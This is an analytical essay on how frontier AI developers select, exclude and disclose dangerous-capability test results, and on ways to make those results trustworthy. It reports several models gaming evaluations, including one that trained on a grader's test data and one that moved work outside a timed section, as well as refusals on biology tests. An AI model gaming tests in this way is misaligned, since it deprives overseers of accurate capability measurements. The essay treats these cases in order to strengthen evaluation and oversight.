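For example, suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a long task. It cheats in five, succeeds without cheating in two and fails without cheating in three. The success rate is 20% if the cheats count as failures, 40% if the tester drops them and 70% if they count as successes. If the model cheats in all 10 attempts, dropping them leaves no data. This happened to METR on several informative long tasks, and it had few others to rely on. The Decoder reports that of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more.

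Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved the task honestly. Dropping them assumes that it would have done as well on those attempts as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. Counting them as successes makes sense only when the cheating demonstrates the skill under test. Breaking into the grading system is evidence of skill in a hacking assessment, but copying a hidden answer shows little about research ability.

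METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Testers can sometimes avoid the choice by closing the loophole and running the task again. Anthropic did this for some of Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a web-search test, after finding that the model had reached 11 answers in unintended ways. After the leaks were blocked, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points. In another configuration, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong without rerunning them.

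For Mythos Preview's tests of automated AI research, Anthropic checked every transcript for cheating, refusals, and problems with the tools or test environment, and excluded the affected attempts from the final scores. People also reviewed all the highest-scoring attempts. The model had found two new ways to cheat. In one task it moved the work outside the timed part of the program, and in another it trained a forecasting model on the grader's test data.

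Extra review of the highest scores can remove false successes but can't find false failures, so on its own it would make a model look less dangerous. Anthropic reduced this problem by checking every transcript, which can reveal broken tools or refusals in low-scoring attempts. Its note on these exclusions doesn't give the number of attempts dropped, but that matters less here because the model passed most of the thresholds anyway and Anthropic did not use the results for its risk decision.

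When a technical fault affects a whole test, the obvious remedy is to rerun it. Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could handle a million, so it reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and updated the scores.

When a model refuses a task, evaluators need to test a different version of it, because rerunning the same one may just produce another refusal. For several biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believed this had little effect on its conclusions.

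### What to decide before seeing the results

A developer needs to set the number of runs and the stopping point before testing starts. Suppose it plans 59 attempts and will rule out a 5% success rate if all of them fail. A model with exactly that rate has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer discards every batch that contains a success and starts again, the model's chance of passing at least once in five batches rises to about 22%. A developer that wants to tolerate one success can keep the chance of passing at about 5% by planning 93 attempts from the start.

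The developer should choose the measure and its limit together, since a limit for pass@1 is wrong for pass@12 or for the best score by any checkpoint. The developer should also name the checkpoints, tasks, scaffolds and confidence level in advance. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that if testers choose the stages, number of attempts or passing rule after seeing results, the usual error rate no longer applies and they have to calculate a new one.

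Rules for spoiled runs are the easiest to bend after the results are in, because almost any failed attempt contains something odd. Before testing, the developer should define cheating, refusals and technical faults, and decide whether each will be counted as a failure, prompt a rerun or require a different model version. The people applying those definitions should not know how an exclusion would affect the score, and should check low scores as carefully as high ones.

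Some unexpected discoveries justify departing from the plan. If a tester finds a much better scaffold halfway through, keeping to the plan could hide a real danger, so the developer should use the new scaffold and report its result alongside the planned one. If the planned runs fail to rule out a dangerous capability, the developer should never use a late change to claim that the capability has been ruled out without doing a fresh set of runs.

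## What would disclosing every run achieve?

Disclosing every run would show readers whether a developer had selected a score and let them correct for the selection. Readers can't do either with a single published score, because it looks the same whether it came from the only run or the highest-scoring of fifty. How much they would gain from full disclosure depends on whether anyone can check that the record is complete, and on whether developers would test less if they had to reveal every run.

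### What one score tells a reader

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 37% on a 20-task hacking test, where repeated runs have a standard deviation of 11 points. If this was the only run, 37% is the best estimate of the true score. If it was the lowest of five runs, the best estimate is about 50%. A reader who finds both possibilities equally likely, and knows nothing else about the model, would estimate about 43%.

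| What the reader knows | Best estimate | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 37% was the only run | 37% | 11 points |
| 37% was either the only run or the lowest of five | 43% | 11.3 |
| 37% was the lowest of five | 50% | 7.4 |
| All five scores | Their average | 4.9 |

These figures assume normal noise. Telling readers only that a score is the lowest of five improves precision by more than half as much as disclosing all five scores would. Readers can't get the number of scores from Yang and Chen's curve.

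The lowest of five runs is a better guide to a model's capability than one run picked at random, provided the reader knows it is the lowest of five. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Strategic Sample Selection*. They compare the highest results from a large batch with the same number of random results. With normal noise, the highest results vary less from batch to batch than random ones do, so a reader who allows for the selection makes fewer mistakes. With exponential noise, which has a long tail of high values, the highest results vary more and the reader does worse. Even with normal noise, a developer can destroy information by publishing only the scores beyond some cutoff.

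### Why silence doesn't count as bad news

In theory, readers could force developers to disclose their scores by assuming the worst about any developer that doesn't. Suppose everyone knows that a developer has run a capability test once and can't lie about the score, which is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80. If the developer says nothing, readers at first assume the average, 50, so a developer with 60 or 80 will publish. Readers then realise that a silent developer must have scored 20 or 40, so they assume 30, and a developer with 40 publishes too. Only a developer with 20 stays silent, and readers can then infer its score. Economists call this unravelling. In a test for dangerous capabilities, developers with the lowest scores publish first, because low scores look better.

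The argument fails when readers can't tell whether a developer ran the test. If half of all developers never ran it and therefore report nothing, readers should expect a score of about 43 from a silent developer. A developer that scored 40 then does better by staying silent and looking like one that never ran the test.

Repeated testing makes the problem worse. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) analyses an agent who wants a decision-maker's approval whether or not it is deserved. The agent can pay for as many tests as it likes and hide the bad results, and it can't prove that it did *not* run a particular test. Because the agent decides after each result whether to continue, the decision-maker can work out the agent's plan but not the number of tests. If the agent had to fix its spending on tests at the start, the decision-maker could deduce how many it ran,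 and unravelling would return.

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, each test gives the correct result 80% of the time, and the agent presents three favourable results. How strongly those results support the claim depends on how many tests the agent was prepared to run to get them.

| Tests the agent was prepared to run | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 3 | 98% |
| Up to 10 | 76% |
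| Up to 20 | 56% |

In Felgenhauer and Schulte's analysis, an agent can still persuade the decision-maker, because the decision-maker can demand so many favourable results that an agent with a false claim would usually give up before collecting them. The required number rises when the agent has more to gain or tests are cheaper. If the agent can present only a limited number of results and has too much to gain, it cannot persuade the decision-maker.

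A frontier developer comes close to that last case. It has a lot to gain, its automated tests are cheap compared with the value of a launch, and a results table has room for one number per test. But Felgenhauer and Schulte leave out any later check on the claim. Customers can test a released model themselves, which should discourage exaggerated product scores, but they can do much less to check the result of a danger test run on a helpful-only checkpoint.

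Readers also don't always allow for selection, even when they have reason to expect it. In a laboratory experiment, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2024), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, found that some participants partly ignored that the evidence they saw had been selected. The experiment also suggested that choosing which evidence to show often distorts communication more than withholding evidence does. Publishing the number of runs would therefore help inattentive readers only if it appeared right beside the score.

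### When hidden testing does no harm

A regulator doesn't always prefer to see every result if the company decides how much testing to do. In *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Herresthal (2022) considers a regulator who can withdraw a product and a company that can test it for free until a deadline. Both want dangerous products off the market, but the regulator demands more certainty that a product is safe.

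Here is an invented example with Herresthal's structure. Of 100 similar products, 82 are safe. Testing would prove that 60 of these are safe and that 8 of the other 18 are dangerous. The remaining 32 products would have inconclusive results, and 22 of them (69%) would be safe. The regulator keeps a product on the market only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe, so it would allow all 100 without testing but withdraw the 32 with inconclusive results after testing.

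| The company wants to keep a product that is at least | If every result is public | If the company may hide results |
|---|---|---|
| 60% likely to be safe | It tests. The regulator withdraws all 18 dangerous products and 22 safe ones. | It tests. The regulator withdraws 8 dangerous products. |
| 30% likely to be safe | It doesn't test. The regulator withdraws nothing. | It tests. The regulator withdraws 8 dangerous products. |

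The company with the 30% standard avoids public testing because it would lose 32 products it wants to keep. If it is allowed to hide results, it tests everything, reports only the 8 products it also wants to withdraw, and stays silent about the rest. The regulator accepts this silence because 82 of the other 92 products, or 89%, are safe. Allowing hidden results is therefore better for both sides when their standards are far apart, and worse for the regulator when they are close.

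This result is a serious argument against requiring disclosure while leaving the amount of testing to the company, but it doesn't fit frontier AI perfectly. The regulator accepts silence only because the company is equally silent about products it has proved safe, whereas frontier developers publish their reassuring results. In the example, a regulator who saw those 60 results would know that silence meant an inconclusive test, and the benefit of hidden testing would disappear.

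Developers also need most of their test results to build the product, so they wouldn't stop testing. They might drop expensive, optional work, such as fine-tuning a model on biological data to see how dangerous it could become. Requiring a minimum amount of testing would address this, and occasional inspection might too. Herresthal finds that when hidden testing is better for both sides, the regulator does best by seeing the hidden results sometimes but not always. In the example, the company with the 30% standard would still test if the regulator had up to about a 19% chance of seeing everything.

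### What a complete record would contain

A complete record would be a log with an entry for every run a developer started, whether or not it finished. The entry below is invented and describes the 65% run of the helpful-only model from the earlier hacking example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 412, opened before the run began on 3 March and closed on 4 March |
| Checkpoint | Helpful-only model C, with a fingerprint of its weights |
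| Test | Hacking test, version 3, 20 tasks |
| Settings | Standard scaffold, long reasoning, 2 million tokens per attempt |
| Purpose | Run 2 of 5 planned for the rule-out |
| Exclusions | One attempt at task 14, after a server fault; repeated under a rule set in advance |
| Score | 13 of 20 (65%), or 12 of 20 (60%) if the fault counts as a failure |
| Results by task | Restricted file |
| Where the score appeared | Internal capabilities report; not in the system card |

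A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if the file changes. It lets an auditor confirm, without seeing the weights, that two entries describe the same checkpoint.

Opening each log entry before its run starts matters most, because staff who wrote entries afterwards could leave out the runs they disliked. If entries are numbered, deleting one leaves a gap in the sequence. A developer could also make later edits detectable by sending an outsider a fingerprint of the whole log every week.

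Staff could still start a run without opening a log entry. An auditor could look for such runs by checking the company's computer records of test jobs against the log. If 5% of test jobs were missing from the log, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the computer records are complete, so the auditor needs access to the company's systems as well as the log.

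Readers could use such a log to recalculate a result as an average, a maximum or an upper confidence bound. They could see how much scores usually change between a near-final checkpoint and the released model, the figure missing from the o1 dispute. They could also tell whether a developer had reported an unusual run.

The log wouldn't reveal how well the model could have done with a better scaffold. It also wouldn't remove the bias that comes from adjusting training to a test, although the order of the entries would at least show that this had happened.

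### What existing proposals ask for

The most detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for chemical and biological tests in system cards, intended to be both rigorous and practical for developers. Its criteria include reporting the version tested, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to three system cards from spring 2025, partly to find out which criteria developers would struggle to meet.

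The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less specific. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, it asks organisations to document the test sets, metrics and tools they used, which they can do without publishing anything.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with independent testing, focuses on access. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and asks that outside evaluators have the same access to systems, data and tools as the senior staff who assess risk. For its work at OpenAI, METR will have access to checkpoints, to recorded attempts from training and testing, and to monitoring records from one large training run.

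| Source | What it covers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Version, number of runs and uncertainty for each chemical or biological test in a system card | The public |
| NIST | Test sets, metrics and tools | The organisation, unless it chooses to publish |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Whatever senior risk staff can see | Outside evaluators, who publish their findings and evidence |
| METR's agreement with OpenAI | Checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records from one training run | METR |
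| *The Leaderboard Illusion* | The score of every private variant submitted to Arena | The public |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* comes closest to calling for full disclosure, but only for tests on a public leaderboard, where the operator already has all the scores. None of the five calls for a developer to publish a list of every internal test run, including abandoned runs and those on unreleased checkpoints. A developer could satisfy STREAM by accurately reporting five runs of one checkpoint and omitting four other checkpoints it tested.

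Outside reviews have similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, compiled a table of the dangerous-capability tests for eight developers' models from 2025. For four of the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai), it records that the final round of biological and chemical tests used the released version. The table also lists prompts, tools, human comparisons and metrics, but not the number of runs or checkpoints.

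### What happened when medicine registered its trials

Medicine faced a similar problem because a drug company could run several trials, or measure several outcomes in one trial, and publish whatever looked best. Herresthal recounts that critics accused GlaxoSmithKline of withholding data that linked its antidepressant Paxil to suicidal behaviour in teenagers. A review by the research network Cochrane concluded that Roche had withheld trial data to make its flu drug Tamiflu look more effective.

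The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of clinical trials, in 2000. Leading medical journals then announced that they would publish a trial that began in or after July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required their sponsors to post the results, normally within a year of completion.

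Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. About half of the later trials found a benefit on another measure of heart health, which their researchers might once have presented as the main result.

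This suggests that registration stopped researchers from choosing outcomes after the fact, but the comparison isn't an experiment. Heart treatment improved over the same decades, which made it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit. The comparison also covers only 55 trials from a single funder.

Trial registration didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues compared journal articles with registry entries and found that 46 of 147 adequately registered trials (31%) had a different main outcome in the article. The switch favoured a significant result in 19 of the 23 cases where they could judge its effect. In *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found 58 with discrepancies that needed a correction.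 They wrote to the journal about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

Registration made these switches visible, but somebody still had to compare the two records, and journals often did nothing when told about a switch. AI developers could likewise file complete logs that nobody checks against their system cards.

The comparison with medicine holds in the ways that matter most for hidden selection, because trial sponsors and AI developers both produce many results, have a stake in which ones people see, and report to readers who can't reconstruct the rest. It is weaker in three other respects. A sponsor can't easily conceal a trial that takes years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, while a test of an AI model may take an afternoon and leave traces only on the developer's computers. A developer also keeps training its model between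 tests, whereas a drug stays the same during its trial. Finally, journals could refuse to publish unregistered trials, but a developer can publish its own system card, so any legal duty to disclose would have to replace the pressure that journals put on trial sponsors.

New rules can also push people towards other kinds of misconduct. Maziarz argues in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that registering studies in advance makes it harder to suppress disappointing results but leaves scientists' incentives unchanged. Felgenhauer's theoretical analysis, *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (2021), finds that requiring preregistration can discourage selective reporting but lead some researchers to fake studies, which is worse. A developer that had to log every run might be tempted to use a weak scaffold for its dangerous-capability tests, which would keep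 the scores low even with a complete log.

### Objections to full disclosure

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, including details of computing power and training.

The danger of disclosure comes mostly from revealing the tasks, the answers and the methods that raised the score. An attacker would learn very little from a table showing that five checkpoints scored between 42% and 55% on a virology test, but could learn a lot from a description of the prompt that added 13 points. Developers could therefore publish scores and counts while restricting the rest.

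Trade secrets are harder to separate from the scores. A dated series of checkpoint results shows competitors how quickly a model improved and which stage of training helped most. A developer could replace dates and training details with labels such as "late snapshot A", but competitors might still learn something from the number of checkpoints and the gaps between them. This is a reasonable argument for delaying publication or filing the record confidentially, but not for presenting a selected score without disclosing the selection.

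The volume of data is a weaker objection. In the earlier example with 180 runs, a table with one row for each of the 36 configurations could give the number of runs, the average, the lowest and highest scores, and the number of exclusions. Real developers test many more configurations, most of them for routine checks during training. They could publish only the rows for tests behind a headline score or a rule-out, and keep the full log for auditors. The public summary must still count every run of those tests, or the developer would again be choosing which runs to report.

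From summary statistics alone, readers couldn't check whether the same tasks failed in every run or calculate how closely the checkpoints' scores were related. They could still estimate how far a best or worst score was from a typical one, which is the main thing they can't do now.

Filing the log confidentially protects the remaining secrets and addresses part of Herresthal's problem. If only a regulator or evaluator sees the full log, the developer has less reason to fear that a rival or a journalist will seize on one strange run. But if the regulator or evaluator can delay a release, the developer still has a motive to avoid tests that might produce awkward results, so a confidential log should come with a minimum set of tests.

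### Outside evaluators and control over publication

An evaluator inside the company could read the whole log, compare it with the job records and tell the public whether a published score was typical. Until recently, evaluators had neither the access nor the freedom to do this. In a Future of Life Institute survey about o3, OpenAI said that outside testers could publish independently if they tested the released model. Findings from before the release were covered by confidentiality agreements or needed OpenAI's approval, and the company had the final say over what went into its system cards. OpenAI could therefore decide what the public learned from tests done while its checkpoints were still changing.

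In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and be protected from retaliation for unflattering findings. The company could request redactions for reasons such as intellectual property, privacy and security, but only through a time-limited process.

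Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture doesn't appear to meet the forum's condition on independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

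OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI gives each assessor only what it considers necessary for a particular assessment, which can include checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data.

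Apollo Research's terms show how control over publication has changed. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports.

| Question | OpenAI's terms for testing before release, around the time of o3 | Apollo's terms at OpenAI, November 2026 | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to publish? | OpenAI must approve | Apollo, subject to redaction | The evaluator |
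| What can the company remove? | No stated limit | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Only information that affects critical interests, for a limited time |
| Can evaluators use conversations with staff? | Not stated | Only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently | They should be able to speak to staff directly and candidly |

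Apollo's terms are a clear improvement, but OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion. The rule on conversations could matter for hidden selection, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a team abandoned a run after seeing a poor score. If OpenAI refused to confirm the employee's account and the job records didn't show the abandoned run, Apollo could report the refusal but not the account.

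Staff may also hesitate to talk. A CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

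OpenAI says its first assessments under these agreements focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. According to the plan Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and for failures that the company's own tests missed. The agreements weren't designed to check whether capability scores were selected from several runs or checkpoints, but METR's work needs several checkpoints and the recorded attempts, much the same materials an auditor would need to count the runs behind a published score.

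An evaluator with such access could publish how many runs and checkpoints a score came from, and where it fell among them, without revealing any dangerous detail. If the company removed the count, an evaluator on terms like Apollo's could say so and explain how the removal limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that the company had chosen to withhold the count, and they would have good reason to treat the omission as bad news.

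## Can the assessed model be fixed in advance?

A developer can fix the assessed model in advance by recording a fingerprint of its weights before the test and releasing only those weights. This would settle most disputes like the one over o1, but the software around the model could still change, and the fingerprint wouldn't show how many checkpoints the developer had already tried. The European, Californian and Illinois rules require an assessment or a report before release, but don't require a developer to commit to a checkpoint and test plan before testing.

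### How advance commitment works

Advance commitment has six steps:

1. The developer writes a test plan that sets out the tasks, the number of runs, the treatment of spoiled runs and the score that would rule out the danger.
2. It fixes the settings, including the scaffold, tools, reasoning effort and system prompt.
3. It names the checkpoint it intends to release, and any helpful-only version it will test as well.
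4. It computes a fingerprint of each set of weights and gives the fingerprints and the plan to an outsider, who records the date.
5. It runs the tests as planned and reports every run.
6. It releases the fingerprinted version, or tests again if it has changed the weights.

The assessment plan should be written before the checkpoint exists, because a developer that has already tested a checkpoint can write a plan that it knows the model will pass.

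A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is quick to compute and very hard to fake. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. A dishonest developer would need around 2¹²⁸ attempts to find two sets of weights with the same code, far more than any computer could make. A model with a trillion two-byte weights fills 2 terabytes, which a computer processing a gigabyte per second would fingerprint in about 33 minutes.

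The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer can publish it. But a rival could work out a short test plan from its code by computing the codes of many likely plans and looking for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the plan before computing the code, and revealing the plan and the number later.

### What a fingerprint proves

A matching fingerprint proves that two files contain the same weights, but somebody still has to check which file the developer is using. Anyone can check this for a model with downloadable weights. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, customers see only its answers, so an auditor needs access to the servers to check.

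Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. The compressed file has a different fingerprint, even if the model behaves almost identically, so the developer should test and fingerprint the version that customers will use.

| What the developer did | Would a fingerprint of the weights reveal it? | What else would? |
|---|---|---|
| Released different weights from those it tested | Yes, if someone checks the model in use | A comparison of both versions' scores might |
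| Tested the same weights before filing the plan | No | A complete log of runs |
| Tested ten other checkpoints and dropped them | No | A complete log of runs |
| Changed the system prompt | No | A fingerprint of the prompt |
| Added tools or allowed longer reasoning | No | A dated record of the settings |
| Changed the safety filters | No | Fingerprints of the filters |

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would have had identical fingerprints, because they differ only in their safeguards. Fable's safeguards also changed soon after its launch. In an 11 June correction to the system card, Anthropic (2026) described a new version of the filter that stops Fable from helping people build rival frontier models. In Anthropic's apps, the new filter automatically passes such requests to an older Opus model, but customers who connect their own software get a refusal unless they arrange otherwise.

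Anthropic also found that the model had become worse at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat service, and planned to improve the training of later models. A fingerprint of the weights would have been the same before and after the prompt change.

A helpful-only version has different weights from the release candidate, so fingerprints of the two files identify them but don't prove that the developer made one from the other. An auditor would need the training records to check this.

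### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models but doesn't specify a checkpoint. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the details. Companies can sign the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

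Signatories must complete a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", but they may not have to test the final version, because they don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". Their safety margin must account for uncertainties such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment". A developer could therefore rely on an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with o1, if it could justify the margin.

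It would have to make that case to the AI Office, the EU body that receives signatories' model reports. A report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and describe how scores compare across versions. These requirements would give the AI Office much of the information that readers of the o1 card lacked, although the developer initially decides which results are relevant.

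The Code uses "model" broadly. In the European Commission's glossary, the term generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and widely used ones. Two versions may differ only in their tools or safeguards. A developer that tested one fingerprinted file would therefore not have tested everything the term covers.

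Signatories must update their report when they have reason to believe that a change has "materially undermined" their case that the risk is acceptable. The Code's examples of such changes include further post-training, new tools and more computing power for each answer. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment "before the change is made available on the market". This is the strictest retesting rule in any of these laws and codes, but the Code gives no numerical threshold for "materially". Signatories must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

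The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Its scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, "within a negligible margin of error", although the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The older model must have had a full assessment or been on sale before the Code came out. This stops a developer from approving a series of slightly stronger models by comparing each one only with the last. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

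The Code requires signatories to approve their safety framework, including measurable risk levels, at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. But testing may be finished by then, and the framework doesn't have to name a checkpoint or a number of runs.

American state laws focus on publishing a report. California's SB 53 applies when a developer releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an older one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The developer must publish its transparency report before or at release (Mayer Brown, 2025). This wording doesn't specify which checkpoint the report's results must describe.

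Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same trigger. From 2028, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report, so each developer sets its own threshold. The section on frameworks, reports and audits doesn't specify which version the developer must test. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so early outside testing doesn't require a report.

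New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized", so New York's law probably leaves developers similar freedom to choose which version is tested.

The Illinois law could still make a voluntary commitment enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and an outside auditor must check this every year from 2028. If the framework promised a test of the final weights, releasing different ones without a retest would break the law. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers have annual revenues above $500 million, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's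 revenue. The rule also gives developers a reason to leave such promises out of their frameworks.

### What companies have promised

According to Anthropic's June 2026 card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when a new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic judges what counts as significant. It doesn't promise in the card to repeat every test on the exact weights that go on sale.

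Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers both new models and updates if they have a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This criterion could cover a small amount of post-training that a rule based on computing power would miss, but OpenAI has to predict an update's effect before deciding whether to assess it.

OpenAI tested the launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini under that version, in the final automated round described earlier. Its card doesn't state how much a launch candidate's score would have to differ from an earlier checkpoint's for the company to repeat its slower tests.

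Google DeepMind's original Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024 and since revised, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Testing every three months would catch slow changes during post-training. But a developer following this schedule could still fine-tune a model for weeks after its last test and release it without testing it again.

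### Exploring first and confirming later

Developers have good reasons not to freeze a model months before release. Anthropic found and fixed serious faults in Claude Opus 4 late in training, partly because of tests on early snapshots. If it had frozen the model before those tests, it would have had to release the model with the faults or fix them and start the assessment again.

A two-stage design avoids this problem. In the first stage, staff and outside evaluators test early checkpoints however they like, look for better scaffolds and report faults to the training team. In the second, the developer freezes the release candidate and runs a short confirmatory test under a plan it has already filed. Only the second stage can show that a danger is ruled out, but a worrying result from the first can still prevent that conclusion, because it is a reason to investigate whether or not anyone planned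 the test.

Under the EU Code, signatories similarly run "lighter-touch" tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release. But the Code doesn't keep the early results separate from the final decision, so a developer may use the same scores to improve the model and to show that it is safe.

A freeze would shorten testing if the developer waited for the final checkpoint before starting, because the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations and few companies would leave a finished model unused for that long. With two stages, most of this time falls before the freeze. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use and test their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks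 before it was announced publicly. A confirmatory test of a few days should fit into a period of that length, even if the weights keep changing for most of it.

Staff may have been using a powerful checkpoint for weeks by the time the developer freezes the release candidate, so testing it then is too late to protect against internal accidents or theft during those weeks. The developer needs a separate assessment before it allows wide internal use.

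A retesting rule can also discourage useful fixes. If any change to the weights delays the launch by a month, staff may leave a minor fault unfixed. A confirmatory test that takes a few days makes this less likely. Developers should also be free to tighten a safety filter immediately and test it afterwards, since waiting would leave users exposed. This exception should not cover retraining the model to fix a fault, because retraining can also improve other skills.

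The biggest practical difficulty is getting enough unseen tasks. If the training team has used a test to improve the model, the model's score on that test is no longer independent evidence. An outside evaluator could keep a separate set of tasks for the confirmatory stage, but good tasks on hacking or biology are expensive to write, and each set becomes somewhat less useful once the developer has seen the results.

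### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model at the end of March 2027 and needs to rule out a dangerous level of hacking skill, which it has set at a score of 60%. The figures below are invented.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 to 26 February | Staff and outsiders explore early checkpoints for 20 working days |
| 1 March | The developer files its test plan with an outside evaluator, who holds two sealed sets of 100 tasks |
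| 15 March | Training stops, and the developer files fingerprints of the release candidate and a helpful-only version |
| 16 to 19 March | Both versions attempt the first set of tasks five times, and evaluators repeat the main behavioural tests |
| 22 March | The developer applies the decision rule |
| 29 March | The evaluator checks the fingerprint on the servers, and the developer releases the model |

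The hacking test involves 1,000 attempts. If each takes two hours and 100 can run at once, the test takes 20 hours.

The developer expects a standard deviation of 4 points between runs and 3 points from the choice of tasks. For an average of five runs, the combined standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + \frac{4^2}{5}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

The plan allows one retest on the second set of tasks if the first test fails. To keep the total chance of a false rule-out at or below 5%, each test uses a confidence level of 97.5%, which requires a margin of 1.96 × 3.5, or about 6.8 points. The developer adds 5 points for better elicitation and 6 for later updates, following the safety-buffer argument. The average score of each version must therefore be below

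$$60 - 6.8 - 5 - 6 = 42.2\%$$

The release candidate averages 37% and the helpful-only version 41%, so both pass. If the helpful-only version had averaged 45%, the developer could have either added the stronger safeguards, or retrained the model, filed new fingerprints and used the second set. After a second failure, it would have had to add the safeguards, because the plan allows no third test.

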